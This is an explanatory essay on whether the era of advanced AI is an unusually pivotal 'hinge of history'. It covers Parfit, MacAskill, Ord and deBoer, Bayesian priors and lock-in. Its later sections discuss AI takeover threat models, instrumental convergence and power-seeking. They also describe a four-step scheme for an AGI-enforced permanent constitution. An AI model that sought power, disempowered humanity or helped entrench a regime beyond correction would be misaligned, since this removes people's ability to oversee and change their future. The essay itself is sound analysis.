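# Is the Period of Advanced AI Development an Unusually Pivotal Time in History?

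## What it means to call a period pivotal or causally dense

The "hinge of history" is a time when people have far more influence over the long-run future than people at other times. The term comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and the debate about it now largely concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers and AI developers expect researchers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and think the years in which this happens will shape the future more than almost any others. Critics reply that people in many ages have thought the same of their own time. *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky as open supporters of the view that the hinge is now.

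Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011) he called them humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", after which its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union he compared the present with the whole history of the universe. If there are no other intelligent beings, he said, only humans can found a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and they could also "blow it". In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gathers these passages and notes that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The talk's one short argument is that people are exposed to dangers such as a large asteroid while they live on a single planet, and will be less exposed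 once they have settled others.

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a similar picture in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan supposed that on many worlds, intelligent life evolves and discovers science, which gives it the power to save and take lives on a new scale. Some civilisations limit what they do and survive this "time of perils", while others perish. Our own time fits this description only if the danger is unusually high now and falls later. If it stayed high for good, humanity would probably have no long future to protect, and if it rose further, some later century would matter more.

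Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first AI to far exceed human intelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", in which case its goals would determine what happens to all the resources within humanity's reach. MacAskill calls this the value lock-in view. Lock-in is an event after which uncertainty about some long-run feature of society is much smaller than before. This definition leaves open whether AI could cause such an event.

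Parfit and Sagan worried mainly about survival, and Bostrom worried mainly about control. People ordinarily use "pivotal" to cover both concerns, but also for periods that are merely hard to predict, crowded with events, or full of chances to do good. A period can have one of these properties without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

### Uncertain outcomes and contingent outcomes

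Outcome uncertainty is how widely a period's possible results differ and how evenly probability is spread across them. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both. If a good long-run future scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and the good one has probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at odds of 99 to 1. A wider gap between the outcomes also raises the variance. With scores of 10 and 0, even odds give a variance of 25.

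Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would have been different if small earlier events had gone otherwise. It differs from uncertainty, and an outcome can have much of one and little of the other. Nobody knows whether an asteroid on an unmeasured path will hit Earth, but no small change in last year's politics would have moved it. At a railway junction with a very reliable signalman, the train is almost certain to go left, although a slight movement of one lever would send it right. Being unable to predict how the next fifty years will end therefore does not show that the ending depends on small events. Likewise, finding that a past outcome depended on a small event does not show that people at the time should have been unsure of it.

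### Measuring how much a period settles

A pivotal period is one in which events settle much of what is still open about the long-run future. One way to put a number on this is the expected share of the variance in the future's value that disappears over the period:

pivotality = 1 − (expected variance at the end ÷ variance at the start)

Suppose the chance of a good future is 50% when the period begins, so the variance of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the end of the period, the chance is either 90% or 10%, with each equally likely. The remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases, so the period has removed 0.16 of the original 0.25, or 64%.

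The word "expected" is needed because a period can also make the future more uncertain. Suppose a good outcome starts with a probability of 90%, a variance of 0.09. There is an 80% chance that the period makes the good outcome certain, and a 20% chance that a crisis lowers its probability to 50%, which raises the variance to 0.25. The expected variance falls from 0.09 to 0.05, so the period has a pivotality of 44%, even though it has a one in five chance of increasing the uncertainty.

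The measure has two awkward features. It is a share of the variance that remained when the period began, so a later period that settled the last 0.09 in the first example would score 100% while removing little more than a third of the original variance. It also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a thriving Earth is worth 1 and a thriving galaxy is worth a billion, nearly all the variance comes from whether people ever settle the galaxy, so a century that permanently fixed Earth's political order without affecting space settlement would score close to zero.

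Other measures of a year's importance work less well than share of variance. *A Toy Model of Hingeyness* (Jacobs, 2020) uses a model in which people choose between two options each year to show why the usual definition of the hinge is not very useful. If a year's importance is the total range of outcomes still within reach, earlier decisions always rank higher, because choices rule out outcomes and never add any. A reader objected in a comment that an early decision can easily have less effect than a later one, both immediately and on later choices. Share of variance allows for this, because an early year whose two options lead to much the same futures removes almost none of the variance.

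A harder problem is that variance can fall because people learned something, even if nothing was settled. Suppose the odds are even again, but some unmeasured fact had already decided the outcome before the period began. During the period, researchers run a test that gives the right answer nine times in ten. Afterwards they are 90% confident one way or the other, and the variance has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09. This is the same 64% fall as before, although nobody changed the future. Asteroid surveys are a real case. According to MacAskill, astronomers have now found all the near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometres and over 95% of those wider than 1 kilometre. The surveys removed a good deal of uncertainty about the future of life on Earth without changing the path of any asteroid.

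One way to distinguish settling from learning is to imagine an observer who knew every relevant fact that was fixed at the start. In the case of the test, this observer has no uncertainty to lose, but when a period really settles something, the observer's uncertainty still falls. This method fails in a fully deterministic world, where such an observer would never be uncertain. A rougher check is more useful in practice. A period settles an outcome only if people could have changed it during the period but could not afterwards. AI development involves both settling and learning. If engineers discover that advanced systems are easy to control, they have learned something that was true all along. It would also settle something if a government used such systems to make itself impossible to remove.

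### Pivotal without being influential

MacAskill asks about a different property, which he calls influence. A period is influential if a unit of resources, spent directly and with the knowledge available at the time, can do an unusually large amount of expected good. "Directly" excludes saving the money for later and spending time recruiting more altruists. In the economist Philip Trammell's model of when philanthropists should give, influence is the factor that converts well-spent resources into good, and it varies by date.

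A time can be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but does not know this and cannot find out. The time is not influential because nothing indicates which choice is better, so the hunter-gatherer cannot use resources to increase expected value. In his earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill concedes that the concept of influence combines how pivotal a moment is with how much people can do about it. Knowledge can therefore make later people more influential even if their opportunities are worse.

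Influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics counts as highly influential, even if they kept silent. Influence also depends on the person, not only on when they live. A farmer in the Central African Republic with no access to the relevant opportunities is no more influential for living in an influential century.

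The definition doesn't specify whose beliefs determine "expected" good. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill explicitly uses the probabilities of people today, yet counts past people's ignorance against their influence. Judged by present-day probabilities, the hunter-gatherer's best available act has enormous expected value, however ignorant the hunter-gatherer was. Mogensen suggests using past people's own moral and factual beliefs to work out what they would have chosen had they tried to do the most good, then using present-day beliefs to judge how much good that choice would have done. The hunter-gatherer's ignorance then counts against their influence, as MacAskill wants. Mogensen still finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear, since changing a society's values seems to count as both.

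### Causal density

The term "causal density" comes from a debate about experiments. Jim Manzi, a software entrepreneur, used it in his City Journal essay *What Social Science Does and Doesn't Know* (2010) to mean "the number and complexity of potential causes of the outcome of interest". His book *Uncontrolled* (2012) makes the case for controlled experiments. The journalist Kevin Drum, in a passage reposted as *Causal density* (2013), described causal density as low for a planet's orbit, where gravity is nearly the only cause that matters; moderate in medicine; and very high in human affairs, where causes interact and have causes of their own.

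Manzi's best illustration is a trial in Minneapolis in 1981 and 1982. Police answering minor domestic-violence calls followed random instructions to arrest the assailant, give advice, or send the assailant away for eight hours. Arrest led to fewer repeat calls, and many cities adopted it. Researchers then repeated the experiment six times in other cities. Arrest reduced reoffending in three of these trials and increased it in the other three. The effect of arrest seems to have depended on local conditions, possibly employment and neighbourhood stability, though Manzi warns that no experiment had tested that explanation.

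For a historical period, causal density can mean how many separate causes could change an outcome within a given time, and how strongly they interact. This stretches the term. Kling, in *From 2012, a review of James Manzi's book*, gives the First World War and the Great Depression as examples of events with many plausible causes, but there is no standard way to count those causes and compare 1914 with 2026. The European alliance system, for example, could count as one cause or twenty. The time unit also matters. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, many more causes would be at work each year, but the number behind each invention might stay the same.

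Even a good count would not show that individual causes had much power. Suppose 101 voters each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, and the majority wins. The result is as uncertain as it can be, but any one vote decides it only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. A slight lean lowers that chance further. If each voter instead votes yes with probability 0.6, yes wins about 98% of the time and a single vote is decisive about 1% of the time. With a million and one voters tossing fair coins, the result is still as uncertain as it can be, but a single vote decides it in fewer than one case in a thousand. MacAskill's 2019 post applies similar reasoning to centuries: the twentieth might have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but an altruist in the seventeenth, when a fifth as many people were alive, might have had more direct impact.

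All this assumes that the voters act independently and that their votes simply add up. Strong interaction between voters can make a single vote decisive or irrelevant. If the other hundred voters all copy the first, the first vote decides the outcome and the others have no effect. This is a simple example of path dependence, the lasting effect of earlier events on which later outcomes people can reach. If instead a party replaces any supporter who defects, no single defection matters. Invention can work the same way when one inventor fails and a rival produces much the same machine.

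Under the odd-even rule, the motion passes if the number of yes votes is odd. The motion still has a 50% chance of passing, but now every vote is decisive, because changing any one of them changes whether the total is odd or even. The result is therefore as contingent as it can be. Yet like the hunter-gatherer, each voter can change the result but can't steer it, because a voter who wants the motion to pass has no reason to prefer yes to no without knowing how all the others voted.

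A footnote in Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* (2021) relies on a similar idea. Karnofsky acknowledges that people in past centuries also affected whatever comes after humans, but argues that their effects were highly chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition. If that is right, causal density makes the distant past contingent without making the people who lived then influential. But this is an empirical claim, and causal density might also prevent people today from predictably influencing the future.

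### Compared with which other times

Calling a period the "most important" requires a comparison, and writers on the subject use several. Parfit compared the next few centuries with the rest of human history. MacAskill tests a bolder claim, the hinge of history claim proper, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, for instance among the top million out of an astronomical number. He deliberately narrows the claim to people alive today because an altruist deciding whether to spend or save should save if the best moment lies ahead, whether it is one century away or ten. His chapter also considers a weaker version that looks only at people living in the next 1,000 years. MacAskill judged the stronger claim quite unlikely, but a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, shows that he has since revised that view.

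Mogensen objects that the all-time version departs from Parfit's idea of a hinge, which is a time when survival is in doubt. The all-time version assumes that humanity will last long enough to fill many star systems, so anyone who knew it was true would also know that extinction was not coming and would see no urgency in preventing it. Mogensen proposes that the claim refer instead to the expected number of future people, which can be huge even if extinction soon is a real possibility. He adds that comparisons with the past matter to spending decisions only as evidence about the future, since we can't spend money in the past.

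Karnofsky makes two separate claims about this century. The first is that it is the most important ever for humans, because afterwards they will no longer be the main force in world events. The second is that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because stable civilisations will lock in their values and spread. If people develop AI this century that automates scientific and technological progress, Karnofsky gives the first claim at least a 50% chance of being true and the second at least 25%. He also imagines early bacteria announcing the most important five billion years and someone in the Scientific Revolution announcing the most important millennium, and these claims could all be right because the periods differ so much in length.

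C. S. Lewis sketched the all-time version of the claim in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage quoted in MacAskill's 2019 post. Lewis wrote that each generation has power over its successors, and that the last generations have the least because few people are left for them to affect. There may be "one dominant age" that frees itself from the past most successfully and controls everyone after it. Lewis placed this age, for the sake of argument, in the hundredth century. Records of growth and population can help show whether the present differs from the past, but not whether it outranks Lewis's hundredth century. A claim about all time also starts from a very low prior probability, because it singles out one generation among everyone who will ever live.

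## The probability argument against a special present

If humanity survives for long, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so a person picked at random would almost certainly not live at the most important moment. MacAskill argues that the evidence that we live at this moment, the "hinge of history", is far too weak to overcome these odds. The essayist Freddie deBoer has made a simpler version of the argument for general readers, using years instead of people. Critics mostly accept the odds for a random person, but deny that people alive today should think of themselves as randomly picked.

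### The base rate

MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, a rule from Bostrom's work that one should reason as if one were a random member of the set of all observers. In a population of n members, the chance of being among the m members with the most of some property is then m/n. Scotland has about 5.4 million inhabitants, so a Scot's chance of being among the hundred funniest is 1 in 54,000. This is a prior, a probability assigned before considering the evidence, and someone who has heard the Scot tell a joke can make a better estimate.

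To apply the rule to influence, MacAskill needs to estimate how many people are still to come. Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. Even at a billion people per century, far below the present level, that allows for ten thousand trillion future people. If their descendants settle one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars in similar numbers, the total is a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, roughly that of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. MacAskill also considers a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people, in which the chance is one in a hundred million.

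Evidence can overturn a low prior if it is strong enough. The Bayes factor measures its strength as the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper gives the formula for the new odds in place of the one for the Bayes factor, but the figures in his text are ordinary Bayes factors.) Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of about 3, and by one convention 100 is "decisive".

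MacAskill doubts that the case that we live at the hinge of history deserves more weight than one good trial. In 2020, that case consisted of informal arguments about future events. It had little data and no well-understood mechanism behind it, and few outside critics had examined it in depth.

A Bayes factor of ten million is more attainable than it sounds, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of more than 14 million. But the arguments for the hinge of history claim are not independent. Many of them share authors and assumptions, so one mistake could invalidate several at once.

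### The ordered pack of cards

MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which is different from improbable. Any particular order of 52 cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68 of being dealt from a shuffled pack, yet nobody doubts the order they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, with each suit running from 2 to ace, everyone suspects that the dealer didn't shuffle. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce the perfect order as any other, but the perfect order has a rival explanation. If the dealer forgets to shuffle a neatly ordered pack one time in a million, the chance of getting the perfect order that way is 1 in 10^6, compared with about 1 in 10^68 by luck. A jumbled order has no such explanation, because an unshuffled pack would not produce it.

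Bad reasoning is the rival explanation for the belief that we live at the hinge of history. People who reason badly about the distant future are fairly likely to decide that they live at its turning point. Very few people do, so anyone who reaches this conclusion should first suspect a mistake. MacAskill names two biases that could cause one. The first is salience, which makes current events easier to take seriously than future technologies that nobody has imagined or past upheavals that everyone now takes for granted. The second is confirmation bias. People who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, among whom he counts himself and Parfit, would find it useful if others thought the risk was high, so they may collect arguments that it is.

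His example of salience is Li Si, a philosopher and adviser in the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states without delay and called the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is not entirely clear-cut, because Qin did conquer its rivals, in 221 BC, and its unification of China shaped the country's politics for the next two thousand years. Li Si may have overrated his moment, but it was important. He was also an adviser pressing for war, and such people have reason to call the moment unique whether or not they believe it.

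People have also underestimated how unusual their own time was. The Roman poet Lucretius noticed that several arts were still improving in his day, and explained this by supposing that the world was young. People had already lived for hundreds of thousands of years with far less invention, so his age was more unusual than he thought. Nobody has counted how often people in past centuries believed their time was decisive, or how often they failed to notice when it was, so the rate of false alarms is a guess.

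This rate matters because it limits how strong the evidence can be. In the first version of his argument, MacAskill supposed that people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that one in a hundred ordinary centuries would show equally convincing signs. He suggested that these false alarms might include the early years of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. Under these assumptions, seeing the signs has a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of one in a hundred million to one in a million.

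The limit depends on how one describes the evidence. The description "this century looks pivotal to the people in it" may well be true of one century in a hundred, while "people in this century have nuclear weapons and are trying to build machines that outthink them" is true of far fewer. A more detailed description can therefore support a larger Bayes factor. But every century has unique details, such as its fashions, that are irrelevant to whether it is pivotal, so the added details only help if a pivotal century would be more likely to have them.

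MacAskill draws a further conclusion that is harder to accept. On Bostrom's account of superintelligence, the arrival of AGI decides the whole future, so the people who live through it are among the most influential ever. MacAskill infers that anyone who finds this hard to believe must reject the account. But that means using the number of future people to predict how AI will behave. In the 1970s, before anyone had modelled the smoke from burning cities, the same method would have counted heavily against nuclear winter, the idea that this smoke could block enough sunlight to threaten humanity. If nuclear winter were possible, the people able to prevent a nuclear war would be among the most influential in history. The method counts only against dangers that people can do something about, but it still gives a confident answer to a question about climate without using any facts about climate.

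### Averaging over short and long futures

The one-in-a-million-trillion figure assumes that the long future will happen. Nobody knows that it will, so the prior has to be an average over futures of different lengths. Mogensen shows that this average is easy to get wrong.

A raffle shows the mistake. Suppose you hold one ticket and don't know whether the organisers sold ten tickets or a million, with each equally likely. Your chance of winning is just over 5%, because there is a 50% chance that they sold only ten. The mistake is to take the expected number of tickets, about 500,000, and conclude that your chance is 1 in 500,000.

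In Mogensen's version, N is the number of people living now or later, in millions. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n if N turns out to be n. Adding up over every possible n gives:

P(top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

Here E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The correct quantity is E(1/N), which differs from 1/E(N), one divided by the expected population. An enormous future dominates E(N) even if it is not very likely, while E(1/N) depends mostly on the chance of a short future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example, is the last. N, counted in millions, would then be 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

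The correction does not change the odds for a long future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is still one in a million trillion. Nearly all of the extra probability comes from futures in which people alive today are influential only because nobody comes after them. People who believe in the hinge usually have in mind a time of perils that action now could bring humanity through, with a vast future to follow. If they are right and the action succeeds, those who took it will be among the most influential of a trillion trillion people, and the prior for that remains tiny. MacAskill included the astronomical population in his definition of the claim, so his number still holds for the claim as he states it. But he can no longer infer from it that people today are unlikely to face a decisive danger.

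Some philosophers add a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for a large population. MacAskill accepts it. The rule multiplies the probability of each possible population by its size, which cancels the 1/n in Mogensen's sum and leaves 1/E(N), the figure that Mogensen rejects. But a person who learns that they are one of the first hundred billion or so people has evidence against large populations, since early positions make up a smaller share of a larger total. This cancels the effect of the self-indication assumption, so the chance that this generation is the last returns to 10% and the prior is again at least 1 in 77,000.

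Mogensen also considers comparing the present with the past. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill can hardly use this figure, because his other main argument is that influence rises as knowledge grows. That argument implies that people today are more influential than any of their predecessors, which is very improbable by his own method.

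### The replies from earliness

People alive today are not in the position of someone who has no idea when they live. They know that they belong to the first hundred billion or so people, and if the future is long, this is an extremely unusual place to be. A short calculation from the online debate about MacAskill's argument shows how much this matters. Let H be the ten billion most influential people ever and E the hundred billion earliest, out of a trillion trillion. A random person has a 1 in 10^14 chance of being in H and a 1 in 10^13 chance of being in E. By Bayes' rule:

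P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = P(E given H) ÷ 10

The trillion trillion cancels out of the calculation. If half of the most influential people are among the first hundred billion people, an early person has a 5% chance of being one of them. MacAskill accepted this calculation, so the dispute is about P(E given H), the share of the most influential people who live early.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, concluded that being early in history is the suspicious part of our position, and that being influential adds little to the suspicion. There are general reasons to expect early people to matter more, including Parfit's point about living on a single planet, Sagan's time of perils, and the ease with which a small population can die out. Shlegeris thought that anyone who still finds our position too strange to believe should mainly doubt that we are early, and so expect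 a short future or suspect that the world is not what it seems.

MacAskill agrees that living on one planet, in a small civilisation where anyone can quickly reach anyone else, is strong evidence of unusual influence. But he doubts that it points to this century, because people may stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and even after they spread through the solar system, messages will cross it in hours. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. If that window is five thousand years long and every century in it is equally likely, this century has a 2% chance, far higher than one in a million trillion.

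MacAskill objected that if earliness alone made people influential, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers would have been more influential than anyone today. He asked whether an altruist with a bag of oats could do more good then or now. One reader replied that a bag of oats was worth much more in the Middle Ages. The exchange did not settle much, but it shows that being early is not enough, because people also need to know what would help.

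Toby Ord proposed a different prior. He considered a decisive event that can happen only once, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, and assumed that its chance is unknown but the same in every century. If all values of this chance are equally likely to begin with, then after n centuries without the event, its chance in the next century is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's law of succession. Ord preferred the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near zero and one and leads to 1/(2n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two formulas give 1 in 2,002 and 1 in 4,002. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two estimates to about 5% and 2.5%.

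MacAskill answers this proposal in a footnote. The result depends heavily on where the count begins. If it starts three centuries ago, near the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, Laplace's formula gives one in five. The rule also implies that the most influential people have very probably lived already. Ord conceded this weakness, since the formula gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without the event. Another objection is that the rule treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". In a world that will only ever contain three people, one of them has to be the most influential, but the formula gives them chances that add up to only three quarters.

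Ord replied to the last two objections that the rule is about events that may never happen and that prevent later ones if they do. This seems right. A very funny person in 2100 does not prevent a funnier one from living in 2200, but a permanent lock-in in 2100 would leave the people of 2200 with much less to decide. This difference between influence and funniness is a good reason for a prior that falls over time, though it doesn't show how fast the prior should fall.

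An exact rate may not be necessary. Someone who gives Ord's 2.5% a weight of only one in ten, and MacAskill's prior the rest, ends up with at least 0.25%. Only someone almost certain that MacAskill's tiny prior is the right one would end up with a probability close to it. MacAskill granted that this point was important. In 2019, after allowing for how early and unusual the present is, he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he described as made up and unstable.

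He has since moved further, citing progress in AI. He told 80,000 Hours that he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Counting years, people and inventions

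In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer uses this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to transform the world soon. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last only another 50,000. A long human life covers 100 of these 300,000 years. DeBoer puts the chance that such a life overlaps with the most important period at 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%. He adds that people naturally tend to overrate their own time, and asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone calls the present special.

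The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, using an argument loosely based on one of Ord's. He begins by checking deBoer's argument against the past. Humanity perhaps came closest to destroying itself in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real. Alexander allows that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 may have been worse, but moving the date back two decades makes little difference on a scale of 300,000 years. Nobody would think that the century from 184,500 to 184,400 BC was as likely as the twentieth century to produce a weapon that could end civilisation.

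Alexander argues that the way to calculate the chance of an event falling in a given period depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so deBoer's method gives the right answer for the largest strike in human history, about 0.03%. The greatest playwright ever is equally likely to be any person, so the chance depends on the share of all people who are alive in the period. About 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, a figure that deBoer also cites. For the most important invention so far, the chance depends on the share of technological progress that happens in the period.

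Progress is harder to measure than years or people. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's lifetime, which is about two thirds of all the growth in history. But this measure gives a small improvement to a modern tractor more weight than the invention of farming. Alexander therefore prefers a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally. On that scale, about 20% of all growth in output and 15% of all growth in productivity happened in deBoer's lifetime, and Alexander settles on 15%. These figures depend on the starting point. The tripling of output is 20% of all growth only if the economy has grown about 240-fold. If it has grown 10,000-fold since the first farmers, the share falls to 12%.

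Alexander then estimates the chance of an economic change as large as the farming or industrial revolution. There have been two of these, so he doubles the 15% to get about 30% for a third within a lifetime. This assumes that such revolutions keep arriving at the same rate per unit of progress, and that the coming decades bring as much progress as the past ones did. DeBoer would dispute the second assumption, because he thinks growth and invention have slowed sharply since about 1970.

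The way time is measured affects how much evidence the claim needs. Raising deBoer's 0.03% to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 330. Starting from 7%, it requires about 1.5, which is weaker evidence than a single marginal trial provides. Alexander has the stronger argument, because people who think the present is pivotal base that view on technology, and none of them believes that important events are spread evenly over the calendar.

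His 15% does not answer MacAskill, however, because it compares the present only with the past, and a long future could contain much more important inventions. The technological clock does narrow the gap. Two hundred more triplings would multiply today's output by more than 10^95, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so probably fewer than two hundred are still to come. If decisive events are spread evenly over triplings, a lifetime that spans one tripling has roughly a one in two hundred chance, or better, of containing a decisive event, however many people live later.

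Alexander's last point is that priors matter less than people think once there is evidence to observe. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because everyone agrees on what the sign looks like and where it stands, while nobody has seen a confirmed hinge of history.

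### The simulation hypothesis

Apart from bad reasoning, the present might look pivotal because we are living in a simulation. Future civilisations might run detailed simulations of their past, with conscious inhabitants who can't tell they are simulated. Bostrom has argued that if many civilisations become able to do this and choose to, simulated people with experiences like ours will far outnumber the originals. Simulators would probably favour some periods over others, as historians today write much more about the Industrial Revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. If simulators have similar interests, someone who seems to live at a pivotal time is more likely to be in a simulation than someone who seems to live in a quiet century.

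MacAskill presented this as a separate argument against the claim in 2019 but left it out of the 2020 paper. He was reluctant to rely on it and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the claim were weak.

The argument works only for people who already take simulations seriously. Suppose someone gives a 0.1% chance to living at the real hinge, 1% to being misled by a convincing but mistaken argument, and 10% to living in a simulation, and that each of these would make the present look pivotal but nothing else would. Once the present looks pivotal, the chances become about 0.9%, 9% and 90%. Each has risen ninefold, so simulation remains the most likely. Someone who starts with the same chances but thinks conscious simulations are impossible would end up with about a 9% chance of living at the real hinge and a 91% chance of being misled.

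Even if the simulation hypothesis is true, the period may still have been pivotal. If the simulators are faithfully re-creating the years in which their ancestors built advanced AI, those years really happened and were important enough for someone to simulate. The simulated people would then be right that the period was pivotal, but mistaken in thinking that they were living in it. This does not follow if the simulators invented the history or changed it to see what would happen.

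The hypothesis also does not necessarily change what people should do, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the same online debate. Suppose there are a thousand simulated copies of each original person, and that an original's choice affects a trillion later lives. The chance of being the original is 1 in 1,001, so the choice still affects about a billion lives in expectation. Copies who reason exactly as the original does will make the same choice, so if they ignore the future because they are probably simulated, the original will ignore it too. The case for ignoring the future would become strong only if the copies were about as numerous as the lives at stake, and a civilisation with that many copies would be spending much of its future re-enacting its past.

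## How advanced AI could settle the long-run future

The evidence that has to outweigh a low prior is mostly theory about what advanced AI could do. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or take control of the world from people. It could also let whoever controls it keep their values or institutions in place for an extremely long time. Any of these outcomes would settle much of what is still open about the future.

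### Extinction and AI takeover

Even human extinction, which seems the clearest case of a permanent effect, might not leave this part of the universe without a civilisation forever. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill judges it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, there is about a one-in-four chance (0.5 × 0.5) that it would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if extinction were certain to leave it empty.

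AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the distant future is therefore judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill compares this to judging whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future, and sees no strong reason to allow one judgement and rule out the other. He grants that human-led futures may be more like each other than like an AI-led one, but thinks they still differ enormously in value.

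One leading argument for expecting AI takeover relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version that strong. If he is right, the case for expecting takeover is weaker than many people assume. His objection does not apply to the possibility that people will use obedient AI to keep power for themselves.

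MacAskill thinks the quality of the future deserves as much attention as survival. *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes his essay, illustrates why. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. But this compares complete solutions to both problems, and he concedes that improving the future is probably harder than protecting it.

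### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about some long-run feature of society, after which far fewer outcomes have a real chance. Human extinction counts as lock-in, but they worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was once possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

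Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is able to do what. A population designed to dislike change might be able to reform its society but never do so. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a dictator's rash decree the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument.

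They measure stability by the predictions of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Learning alone would not change those predictions.

Their main claims are that, once AGI exists, people could preserve detailed values without losing any information and build institutions that would competently pursue those values. They argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it. Leaving aliens aside, the three authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They say much less about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

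### How values could last

Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that stayed loyal to them. Inventions, rebellions and foreign powers also upset their plans. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes developments that could remove each of these obstacles.

An AGI-enforced institution is the most detailed of them. Suppose one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could take four steps:

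1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. Regularly reload the original version to check whether the AGIs now in service, which have gone on learning, still have the original goal.

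MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's AI systems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that regimes could guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones.

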